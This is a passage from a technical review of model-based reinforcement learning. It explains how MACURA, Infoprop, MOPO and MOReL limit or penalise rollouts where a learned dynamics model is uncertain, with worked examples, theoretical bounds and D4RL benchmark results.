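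A schedule such as "1 to 15 steps" applies the same limit everywhere, although a model may be accurate for 50 steps in one region and for none in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) proposed stopping each rollout when it reaches a state where the ensemble disagrees too much. The paper's algorithm, MACURA, otherwise follows MBPO closely.

MACURA compares the members' predicted Gaussians in pairs, using a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that has an exact formula for Gaussians. For each pair it builds an intermediate Gaussian and measures how far the two members are from it. If two members predict the same variance σ² and means that differ by d, the result in one dimension is

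disagreement = d² / (8σ²)

The same gap between means therefore contributes less where the members predict more noise. For the five members in the earlier PETS example, the average over all pairs is about 0.16 near the data and about 16 far from it.

MACURA adjusts its limit on disagreement during training. In each round, it starts many rollouts from real states and finds the 95th percentile of disagreement across their first steps. The limit is the average of this value over all rounds so far, multiplied by a tuning factor ξ. A rollout ends at the first step that exceeds the limit, and MACURA discards that step. Rollouts also have a fixed cap of 10 steps, because small errors can compound even where the ensemble members agree.

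Frauenknecht and colleagues support this with a bound on the gap between simulated and real returns, which depends on the model's worst error inside the trusted region. The algorithm can't observe that error, so it uses disagreement between the networks instead. They justify this by assuming that each network is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics, so that any disagreement comes from a lack of data. On a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, the regions of low disagreement coincided with the regions of low error.

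On the MuJoCo tasks, MACURA learned considerably faster than MBPO, especially on Ant and Humanoid, and its final performance often beat SAC's. Part of the gain came from exploration, because MACURA added correlated random noise to its actions in the main comparison while MBPO acted deterministically. Without the noise, MACURA did much worse on Humanoid. Performance on Humanoid also fell when Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced the stopping rule's threshold with a rule that always keeps a fixed share of the least uncertain transitions, and training diverged when they used a less reliable measure of disagreement.

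The value of ξ also mattered. A high value let the policy exploit the model, but a very low value also made training unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that a strict limit makes the range of simulated data too narrow and that the critic overfits to it. Good values ranged from 0.3 to 30 across tasks, which would make ξ hard to choose offline.

### Infoprop, keeping ignorance out of the rollout

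MBPO and MACURA choose ensemble members at random, and whenever the members disagree, switching between them adds random movement that the real environment does not have. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a one-dimensional random walk. They trained an ensemble on 1,000 real runs and used it to simulate 1,000 more, and the simulated paths soon spread much more widely than the real ones.

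Their method, Infoprop, first combines the members into one Gaussian with mean μ̄ and variance σ̄², giving more weight to members that predict less noise. It estimates epistemic variance, v, from the spread of the members' means around μ̄. It then draws a next state ŝ from a random member and treats it as a noisy measurement of what the real environment would have done. In one dimension, the corrected next state comes from a Gaussian with

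mean = μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄)

variance = (1 − K)σ̄²

where K = σ̄² / (σ̄² + v)

In the PETS example near the data, σ̄² is 0.04 and v is 0.02, so K is 2/3 and the raw draws have a variance of 0.06. The correction moves each draw a third of the way towards the mean and adds a little noise. The corrected states have a variance of 0.04, which is the model's estimate of the environment's noise.

The variance (1 − K)σ̄² also measures how much information the prediction has lost. It is zero if the members agree perfectly and close to σ̄² if they disagree so strongly that the draw gives almost no information about the real outcome. Infoprop converts this variance into an entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and applies two stopping rules. A rollout ends if the loss in one step is above the 99th percentile of the losses on real transitions, or if the total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile,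 which is equivalent to 100 of the model's most certain steps. MACURA needs a low cap on length because it does not track the total loss.

With these changes, Hopper rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed close to the real data, while MBPO's had spread widely after 11. Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on the main tasks, and its rollouts were longer on average on all of them except Ant. Training on Humanoid became unstable near the end, even though the simulated data still matched the real data. On Hopper, the strictest of three thresholds produced the best data but the least stable learning. Normalising the activations in the actor and critic networks fixed the instability, which suggests that the critic was overfitting and that model error was no longer the main problem.

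Infoprop's only precaution is to stop the rollout. Inside the trusted region, it removes the spread caused by epistemic uncertainty and follows the ensemble's combined prediction, on the assumption that this prediction is right on average. If all the ensemble members share an error there, the rollout will follow it. Stopping also has a drawback, because the critic's estimate must then replace all the later rewards.

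The group has since applied Infoprop to hardware in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026), where a small unicycle robot learned to race and clearly outperformed a conventional model-based controller after 11 minutes of real data. The same paper describes Dyna-SAuR, which uses Infoprop rollouts to train a safety filter. The filter replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that avoids both failure and regions where the model is uncertain. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, but it offers no formal guarantee. Both systems keep collecting data, which enlarges the region where their models are reliable. Ni and colleagues later worked offline and stopped rollouts based on uncertainty, without a cap on length.

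### Failure on the DeepMind Control Suite

Nearly all the evidence for MBPO came from OpenAI Gym, which includes the standard hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar bodies and uses the same physics engine, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its episodes do not end when the body falls. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO on both and found that it beat SAC across six Gym tasks but generally did worse than SAC on the 15 Control Suite tasks. On six of those 15, it never improved on an untrained policy (their later paper counts seven). Aligned Latent Models, another algorithm that trains on simulated data, failed in the same way.

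These experiments used single-step rollouts, so compounding error can't explain the failures on the Control Suite. The models were inaccurate even on their own training data. Their prediction error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks, but above 25% on the failed Control Suite tasks and above 100% on the two hopper tasks among them. In 441 tuning runs on two of the tasks, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found no settings that worked consistently. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator, MBPO began to learn but still did not consistently beat SAC. They concluded that the gap was fundamental to this group of algorithms, but noted that DreamerV3, which also trains its policy on simulated experience, performs very well on the Control Suite.

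A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, the same two researchers traced most of the failure to two details of how MBPO trains its model (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025). First, each network learns to predict the state and the reward together, although their scales differ greatly in these tasks. The reward had so little influence on the loss that the model predicted rewards near zero, even where the real ones were much higher. Because most of the training data was simulated, the critic learned to assign low values to all actions. Second, the networks predict the change in state instead of the next state itself, which greatly inflated the predicted variance on these tasks.

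The fix is to put states and rewards on a common scale and have the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed, while keeping its strong results on Gym. MBPO still failed on the two hopper tasks. On one of them, it matched SAC after the removal of touch sensor readings, which jump abruptly on contact and are poorly captured by a Gaussian prediction.

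In their 2025 study, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested whether uncertainty estimates would have prevented the failure. On a task in which a humanoid must stand up, MACURA did no better than an untrained policy until they repaired its model. The same was true of M2AC, an older method that keeps the least uncertain half of the simulated transitions and subtracts a penalty for disagreement from their rewards. The researchers tested only one task, with single-step rollouts, and did not tune either method extensively, but the result fits the diagnosis. MACURA measures disagreement about the next state, so it can accept a transition whose predicted reward is badly wrong. M2AC's penalty further lowers rewards that the model already underestimates.

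## MOPO and the penalty on uncertain rewards

MBPO was built to collect new data as it trains, but it can also run on a fixed dataset. Yu and colleagues tried this in 2020 and compared MBPO with SAC, which learned from the same data without a model. MBPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, with an average normalised score of 23.5 against 4.1. However, it still did slightly worse on average than imitating the recorded actions, which scored 25.1.

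MBPO has no guard against distribution shift. It treats a simulated reward the same whether its model was trained on thousands of similar transitions or none. Model-based offline policy optimisation (MOPO), by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward, and the penalty is larger where the model is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise MOPO closely follows MBPO. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes MOPO as a single iteration of MBPO, because MOPO fits the model once and then only trains the policy.

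### From one-step errors to the return

The argument for the penalty starts by comparing the same policy π in the model and in the real environment, with the same reward function in both. Let V(s) be the real return to expect from state s when following π. For an action a in state s, define

G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] under the learned dynamics − E[V(s′)] under the true dynamics

G is positive when the model predicts a better next state than the real one, where "better" means that the policy would really earn more from there. The telescoping lemma, which Yu and colleagues adapted from earlier work, relates G to the error in the whole return:

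η_model[π] − η[π] = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here η[π] is the real return of π, η_model[π] is its return in the model, and the expectation is over the states and actions that π reaches in the model.

To prove it, imagine a run that follows the model for the first j steps and the real environment from then on, and call its expected return Wⱼ. Then W₀ is the real return, and Wⱼ approaches the model's return as j grows. The difference between the two is the sum

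(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

in which the intermediate terms cancel. The runs behind Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ are identical up to the action aⱼ. After that action, one takes its next state from the real environment and the other from the model, and both then continue in the real environment. Their returns therefore differ by γʲ⁺¹E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)], and adding up these differences gives the lemma.

The lemma needs no separate term for compounding error because it evaluates G at the states the simulated rollout reaches, however far it has drifted. An offline algorithm can generate those states but cannot compute G, which depends on the true dynamics and on V.

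The next step removes V. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, then V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), and

|G(s, a)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) × D(s, a)

where D is the total variation distance between the learned and true distributions of the next state. If D is 0.1, the two distributions place 10% of the probability differently. At worst, the model moves that 10% from the worst possible state to the best, which changes the expected value by 10% of r_max/(1 − γ). If rewards can be as low as −r_max, the range of V doubles and so does the bound.

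Yu and colleagues also give a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This version requires V to change by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance between states. They prefer total variation because this condition is generally impossible to check. But total variation is useless on the MuJoCo tasks because it equals 1 however good the prediction is. The true next state is a single point, and a Gaussian gives any single point a probability of zero. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) uses the Wasserstein version for these tasks. When both the model and the environment are deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted and real next states.

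### The penalised reward and its guarantee

The true dynamics still appear in the bound, so Yu and colleagues assume that the algorithm has an admissible error estimator. This is a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as the distance between the learned and true dynamics at every state and action. MOPO's theoretical version then replaces the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) for total variation. Combining the lemma with the bound gives

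η[π] = Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) − γG(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ)]

The right-hand side is the policy's return in the model with penalised rewards. It never exceeds the real return, so every policy does at least as well in reality as in the penalised model. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return.

A lower bound could be safe but useless if it were far too low for every good policy. Theorem 4.4 in Yu and colleagues' paper addresses this. Let ε_u(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that π meets in the model:

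ε_u(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[u(sₜ, aₜ)]

Then the learned policy satisfies

η[π̂] ≥ η[π] − 2λε_u(π) for every policy π

The return of MOPO's policy is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λε_u(π) to allow for the uncertainty along π's path. The factor of two arises because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λε_u(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again.

If π is the behaviour policy, its path through the model should stay near the data and ε_u should be small, so MOPO should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy. If π is the best possible policy, how far MOPO falls short of it depends on how well the data cover its path. The theorem implies that MOPO finds the best policy when the model is perfect and u = 0 everywhere. However, *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that methods of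 this kind often collapse when given a perfect model.

MOPO's guarantee requires u to be large enough at every state and action, including those far from the data. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) places MOPO in a wider family called pessimistic value iteration. The general guarantee for this family similarly requires that, with high probability, the penalty be at least as large as the error in the critic's target everywhere.

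The guarantee is also very loose. If γ = 0.99, r_max = 3, and u averages only 0.01 along the behaviour policy's path, then ε_u is 1 and λ is 297. The theorem then allows a shortfall of 594, even though no policy can have a return above 300.

### How large the penalty should be

A small example shows how λ changes the agent's choice. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 1 and u = 0.05, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 3 and u = 0.5. Considering only the immediate reward, the two are equally attractive when

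1 − 0.05λ = 3 − 0.5λ

which gives λ ≈ 4.4.

| λ | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Unfamiliar |
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.5 | Unfamiliar |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Familiar |
| 297 | −13.85 | −145.5 | Familiar |

Whether λ = 5 is better than λ = 1 depends on whether the prediction of 3 is a model error, which the agent can't observe. If it is an error, the larger penalty avoids a mistake, but if the prediction is right, the agent gets 2 fewer units of reward.

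With λ at its theoretical value of 297, the predicted reward has almost no influence. The agent would give up 2.97 units of reward, nearly the whole possible range, to reduce u by 0.01. It would do better to end the episode at once, for instance by falling over, than to keep collecting −13.85 per step. For halfcheetah, Akgül and colleagues cite a maximum reward of at least about 11.7 per step, which would put the theoretical λ at about 1,158.

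Yu and colleagues used far smaller weights, setting λ to 1 on eight of the twelve datasets, 5 on two, 0.5 on one and 2 on one. These values are not directly comparable with the theoretical ones, because total variation never exceeds 1, while the size of the u they implemented depends on the units of the state. They chose λ by tuning, not from the theory. On most datasets they tried values of 1 and 5 with rollouts of 1 and 5 steps, and kept the pair that performed best in the real environment. Fu and colleagues had warned against this practice.

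Lu and colleagues ran an automated search over the penalty weight λ, the rollout length, the number of models and the penalty formula. The best values of λ ranged from 0.21 to 39, and the average score rose from 34.2 in their own run of MOPO to 65.2 with the settings the search found. On the hopper medium-expert dataset, the search kept MOPO's penalty formula but raised λ from 1 to 39, the rollout length from 5 to 43 steps, and the number of models from 7 to 12. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8.

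Lu and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no separate tuning for each dataset. It adjusts λ during training to bring the average penalty on the recorded data to 1. With this rule, 20-step rollouts and a different penalty formula, the average score was 49.0, well short of 65.2 but better than MOPO's score with settings chosen separately for each dataset.

### The error estimate in the implementation

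No one can compute an admissible estimator without knowing the true dynamics. The implemented version of MOPO uses the variances that the ensemble members predict:

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Σᵢ is the covariance matrix of member i's Gaussian, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Yu and colleagues describe this quantity as the largest standard deviation in the ensemble.

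This is an odd choice for a method meant to penalise uncertainty caused by a lack of data. As in PETS, a member's predicted variance is nominally a measure of noise, and MOPO's u leaves out the disagreement between members. Lu and colleagues call it "Max Aleatoric" and describe a breakdown between theory and practice in this literature. u may be smaller than the model's error, because the predicted variance is unreliable away from the data.

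Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator lacks theoretical guarantees, and defend it mainly on the grounds that it works well in practice. They wanted it to capture both kinds of uncertainty, and argue that a learned variance can recover the environment's noise while an ensemble helps with limited data. They take the maximum over the ensemble members to make the estimate more cautious, since one member with a high variance is enough to produce a large penalty.

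Benechehab and colleagues give a better reason why it might. MuJoCo's dynamics are deterministic, so all the model's error comes from too little data or from the limits of the network. The variance the network learns is therefore an estimate of the size of its own errors, and if well calibrated, it can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. They found that a single well-calibrated model that predicts the components of the next state one after another could outperform an ensemble on D4RL.

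This reasoning does not hold in noisy environments, where the model may predict high variance only because an action's outcome is random, even if the dataset contains thousands of examples of that action. MOPO would then penalise the action as if it were unknown. For example, it could heavily penalise a drug whose effect varies between patients, despite ample data, and barely penalise a rarely used drug because the model is wrongly confident about its effect.

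MOPO uses MBPO's training loop but subtracts λu from each predicted reward before storing the transition. The rollout continues through uncertain states, so the policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states if the later rewards make up for the penalties. MOReL, developed at the same time, uses a hard threshold instead.

### Results on D4RL

The original results compare MOPO with four learning algorithms and with imitation. BRAC-v is a model-free method that penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour policy. The table leaves out BEAR, another model-free method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. All values are normalised scores, and the MOPO scores are averages over six training runs.

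| Dataset | Imitation | SAC | BRAC-v | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah random | 2.1 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 |
| hopper random | 1.6 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| walker2d random | 9.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| halfcheetah medium | 36.1 | −4.3 | 45.5 | 28.3 | 42.3 |
| hopper medium | 29.0 | 0.8 | 32.3 | 4.9 | 28.0 |
| walker2d medium | 6.6 | 0.9 | 81.3 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
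| halfcheetah medium-replay | 38.4 | −2.4 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
| hopper medium-replay | 11.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 11.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 35.8 | 1.8 | 45.3 | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| hopper medium-expert | 111.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 56.0 | 23.7 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 6.4 | −0.1 | 66.6 | 7.6 | 44.6 |

MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets and averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO and 30.0 for BRAC-v. It did best on the medium-replay datasets, which contain varied behaviour. On the medium datasets, BRAC-v beat MOPO in all three environments. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these datasets vary too little for the model to generalise well. Staying close to the behaviour policy is safer there.

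Hopper medium-expert is a striking exception. Half of that dataset comes from an expert, and imitation scored 111.9, but MOPO scored 23.7, below MBPO without a penalty. The theorem suggests that MOPO should roughly match the behaviour policy if u is small on the states and actions in the dataset, but here it fell far short of imitation.

Results also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 38.0 on halfcheetah medium-expert and 24.7 on hopper medium-replay. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented MOPO, they came close to the published scores on most datasets but got −0.1 instead of 17.8 on walker2d medium. They also found that the published code contained important details missing from the paper, such as a different weight penalty for each layer of the model.

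The 2020 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later papers use a revised version of the datasets. On that version, Ni and colleagues list an average score of 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for the best method in their comparison.

### Tasks that require leaving the data

Yu and colleagues also built two tasks in which copying the data cannot succeed. For each, they trained a SAC agent for a million steps, kept all of its experience, and replaced the recorded rewards with rewards for a different goal. The half-cheetah had learned to run, but the new reward also depended on how high its body rose. The ant had learned to run straight ahead, and its new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees.

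On the jumping task, the best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO averaged 4,017, MBPO 2,971, and the best model-free method 1,070. On the ant task, MOPO averaged 2,531, compared with 2,333 for BRAC-v, 2,312 for the best recorded episode, and 14 for MBPO. These results are the paper's clearest evidence that a penalised model can support behaviour beyond its data. However, the simulated rollouts in both tasks departed from the theory by using random actions instead of the policy's own. This worked better, perhaps because it exposed SAC to more unfamiliar states.

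The agent's ability to generalise had limits. At 45 degrees, the ant still reached 2,571, compared with 3,169 for the best recorded episode. At 60 degrees, it averaged 841, about the same as the average recorded episode. At 90 degrees, it averaged −503 even though the dataset contained an episode that scored 839, so the penalty did not make the agent fall back on the best recorded behaviour.

Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO on a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent chooses doses of two drugs. MOPO's average return was 13,485, about twice the average in the recorded data (6,747) but below the best (15,986). An agent that could experiment on the simulated patients reached 25,716. Yu and colleagues warn that, without reliable uncertainty estimates away from the data, a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

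### Ablation of the penalty

To find out how much the form of the penalty mattered, Yu and colleagues tried replacing it with ensemble disagreement or the model's true error, taken from the simulator, and also tried removing it. The table gives raw returns, with standard deviations across runs.

| Penalty | halfcheetah medium-replay | walker2d medium-replay | halfcheetah jumping | ant at 30 degrees |
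|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | Not available | 3,819 ± 136 | Not available |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

The penalty made the largest difference on the tasks that require leaving the data. Without it, the ant received almost no reward, and the jumping results varied so widely that some runs must have failed badly. The jumping result should be read with some caution, because MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 on the same task. On the half-cheetah's medium-replay data, removing the penalty left the average unchanged and only made the runs less consistent.

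Predicted variance did about as well as disagreement on the two D4RL datasets and better on the other two tasks. Averaging the members' variances instead of taking the largest made no clear difference on the jumping task, with returns of 4,166 and 4,141 over three runs. Yu and colleagues take the small gap between MOPO and the version with the true error as a sign that their estimate works. But they could compare the two on only two tasks, and MOPO did slightly better on one of them. A penalty can therefore improve a policy without measuring the model's error accurately, and good returns are not proof that u was large enough for the lower bound to hold. Lu and colleagues later compared several penalty formulas with the model's real errors.

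## MOReL and the stop at unknown states

MOPO's penalty rises gradually with the estimated uncertainty. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown, and halts a simulated run as soon as the policy reaches an unknown pair.

### The detector and the HALT state

MOReL first fits a dynamics model to the dataset. It then builds a detector, which labels each pair (s, a) by the total variation distance D(s, a) between the learned and true distributions of the next state:

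- known, if one can guarantee that D(s, a) ≤ α
- unknown, otherwise

The detector marks a state-action pair as unknown when the model's accuracy there cannot be guaranteed, so the model may still be accurate at that pair. More data near the pair can make it known, as can a representation that generalises better, such as one based on physics.

MOReL then adds a state called HALT to the model. A known state-action pair leads to the model's predicted next state, but an unknown pair always leads to HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every step there. Any planner or reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the best policy in this altered process. Earlier online algorithms such as R-MAX also separated known from unknown states, but did so to guide exploration.

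In the two-action example from the MOPO section, the familiar action had a predicted reward of 1 and the unfamiliar one a predicted reward of 3. Suppose that γ = 0.99, that κ = 3, and that the agent can repeat the familiar action forever. The values are then

familiar: 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

unfamiliar: 3 − 0.99 × 3 / (1 − 0.99) = −294

The predicted reward of 3 hardly affects the second value. Even with κ = 0, the unfamiliar action would be worth only 3, because the run would earn nothing afterwards. A positive κ matters when ordinary rewards are negative. An agent that receives −1 at every step would get a higher return by entering a HALT state with a reward of 0. The theory assumes rewards between −r_max and r_max and sets κ to r_max, so that no real state can be worse than HALT.

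### A hard stop or a soft penalty

Yu and colleagues see an advantage in letting the policy pass briefly through uncertain states, as MOPO does, instead of stopping it there. Suppose three uncertain steps, each with a reward of 1 and u = 0.5, lead to a familiar region with a reward of 3 per step and u = 0.05. With λ = 5, crossing is worth about 262 under MOPO and staying put is worth 75, so the policy crosses. Under MOReL, crossing is worth about −296 and staying put is worth 100, so the policy stays. If the model correctly predicts where the crossing leads, MOReL's policy earns 100 when it could have earned 294.

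The hard stop is better if the model is wrong about the crossing. If the real robot would fall on the way, nearly all of MOPO's 262 comes from a region the robot never reaches. MOPO penalizes the three uncertain steps but counts the later rewards almost in full, even though they depend on those steps. Ruling this out in every case would require the enormous theoretical value of λ.

MOReL also works with a less precise uncertainty estimate, because the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. But a state-action pair just below the threshold gets no penalty, so the policy can exploit any model errors there, while a pair just above it ends the rollout with a large penalty.

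### The hitting-time bound

Let η[π] be the real return of a policy π, and η_halt[π] its return in the altered process. Theorem 1 in Kidambi and colleagues' paper bounds the difference in both directions:

η_halt[π] ≤ η[π] + A + B

η_halt[π] ≥ η[π] − A − B − C

where

A = 2r_max/(1 − γ) × D₀

B = 2γr_max/(1 − γ)² × α

C = 2r_max/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

Term A covers errors in the distribution of starting states. D₀ is the total variation distance between the true and learned distributions. At worst, a fraction D₀ of the runs get the highest possible return, r_max/(1 − γ), in the model when they would get the lowest, −r_max/(1 − γ), in the real environment.

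Term B covers model errors at known pairs. If a simulated and a real run start together, they separate with probability at most α at each step, so the chance that they have separated by step t is at most αt. After they separate, their rewards can differ by up to 2r_max per step. Summing 2r_max × αt × γᵗ over all steps gives B. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 3, returns lie between −300 and 300, and α has to be about 0.0001 to keep B near 6.

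Term C depends on the hitting time T, the first step at which π takes an unknown pair in the real environment. If π never takes one, T is infinite and γᵀ is zero. After an unknown pair, the altered process gives a reward of −r_max at every step, while the real environment may give up to r_max. The resulting gap is at most 2r_max/(1 − γ), discounted by γᵀ because it starts at step T. With the same numbers, C is 543 for a policy that first reaches an unknown pair at step 10, 220 at step 100, and 4 at step 500.

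C appears only in the lower bound, so the altered process may greatly undervalue a policy that enters unknown regions, but it can't overvalue any policy by more than A + B. This limit on overvaluation is MOReL's formal protection against model exploitation.

If the planner finds the best policy in the altered process, that policy's real return falls short of the optimum by at most 2A + 2B + C, with C computed for the optimal policy. A and B shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, but C remains if the optimal policy visits state-action pairs that the behaviour policy never visits. With finitely many states and enough data, the behaviour policy never takes an unknown pair, so MOReL eventually does at least as well as it.

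MOReL's guarantee, like MOPO's, requires knowledge of the true dynamics. It also fits the MuJoCo benchmark tasks badly, because the total variation distance there is always 1 and a strict detector would classify every state-action pair as unknown.

### What no offline algorithm can recover

Kidambi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove term C in the worst case. Their proof uses an environment with a row of states and a reward only at the far end. For γ = 0.99, the row has about 47 states, each with three actions. The dataset shows the agent moving back and forth between the first two states and collecting the reward at the far end, but not how to get from one end to the other.

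The best policy crosses in about 46 steps. A policy learned from the data has to guess the right action in state after state, and needs at least 10,000 steps on average, by which time discounting has removed almost all the reward. Most runs start at the far end, where the data are sufficient, so the best policy spends little of its discounted time on unrecorded pairs. If that share is at most ε, every policy learned from the data can fall short by at least

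r_max/(4(1 − γ)²) × ε/log(1/(1 − γ))

With r_max = 1 and ε = 0.2%, the loss is at least about 1.1 out of a possible return of roughly 100. A small gap in the data causes a disproportionate loss because it blocks everything beyond it.

With unlimited data, MOReL's shortfall is at most 2r_max/(1 − γ)² times the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on unknown state-action pairs. The two limits match except for a constant and the logarithm, so no offline algorithm can do much better in every environment. An agent can use a good uncertainty estimate to detect that the passage is missing from the data, but not to recover the missing actions.

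In real environments, unlike in this one, a model can often learn regularities that hold beyond the recorded pairs. The set of unknown pairs may then be much smaller than the set of unrecorded ones. MOPO's success on the angled ant task is an example.

Kidambi and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size from an untrained random policy and a partly trained one. MOReL's return on hopper was 2,354 with the random policy's data and 3,642 with the partly trained policy's data. On halfcheetah, the returns were 2,698 and 6,028.

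### The practical detector

The implemented detector uses four networks with different starting weights and different orders of training examples. If fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that network i predicts, the detector computes the largest distance between any two predictions:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

For the five ensemble members in the PETS example, this is 0.4 near the data and 4 far from it. A pair is unknown if its value exceeds

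threshold = μ + βσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of disc over the recorded pairs. If μ is 0.3, σ is 0.1 and β is 5, the threshold is 0.8, and only the second prediction counts as unknown. This rule compares disagreement with its usual level on the data, and gives no guarantee that the error is below α. How well the largest pairwise difference tracks real error is a separate empirical question.

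When a rollout crosses the threshold, MOReL ends it and gives it one large negative reward, 30 to 200 below the lowest reward in the dataset. MACURA also stops rollouts but applies no penalty. MOReL's rollouts can last 400 or 500 steps, the full length of the shortened tasks in its main experiments.

### Results in 2020

Kidambi and colleagues first tested MOReL on four simulated bodies with five datasets each. It had the best average score in 12 of the 20 combinations, while the next best method, a variant of BRAC, led in five. MOReL led in all ten combinations for ant and hopper but in none for halfcheetah.

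On the original D4RL locomotion datasets, MOReL's average normalised score was 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, a model-free method that lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. MOReL beat MOPO on all eight hopper and walker2d datasets but lost on all four halfcheetah datasets. A hard stop may suit hopper and walker2d because their episodes end when the agent falls, whereas halfcheetah episodes always run to full length. But the two methods also differ in policy training and rollout length, and MOReL assumes a known reward function, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the stop.

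Comparing MOReL with a version that lacks the detector gives clearer evidence that the detector helps. The version without it often matched earlier model-free methods, but on hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d its performance could collapse after a few hundred policy updates, a sign of model exploitation. With the detector, the real return rose almost steadily. Kidambi and colleagues also checked directly for overconfidence by plotting the return in the altered process against the real return during training. The return in the altered process never substantially exceeded the real one. However, they chose the threshold and other settings by running policies in the real environment, so this result may partly reflect tuning.

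The construction is still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method for penalising a model's predictions outside the dataset. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops rollouts in an equivalent way but gives the final state a reward of 0.

### Pessimism when the reward is wrong

HALT affects behaviour even when the recorded rewards carry no information. Suppose we replace every reward in a hopper dataset with zero and set κ = 3. A policy that stays in the known region then earns 0, and one that leaves it immediately earns about −297. If the dataset contains no falls, the policy learns to stay upright without any reward for doing so.

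Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that this effect is general. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward while never leaving the data. They call the resulting long-run tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour if the data have a positive bias, meaning that policies that stay within the data and do well on the wrong reward also do well on the true one.

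In a grid-world example, an agent has to reach a key without touching lava. The dataset has 100 successful episodes and 400 that end early in lava. Imitation copies the more common path and scores −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm gets the best possible score, 0.92, whether it is trained with the true rewards or with zero, random or negated ones. Staying within the data leads it to the key because only the successful episodes continue to the end.

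Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The table gives normalised scores for ATAC, one of the two algorithms they describe as provably pessimistic.

| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
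| walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

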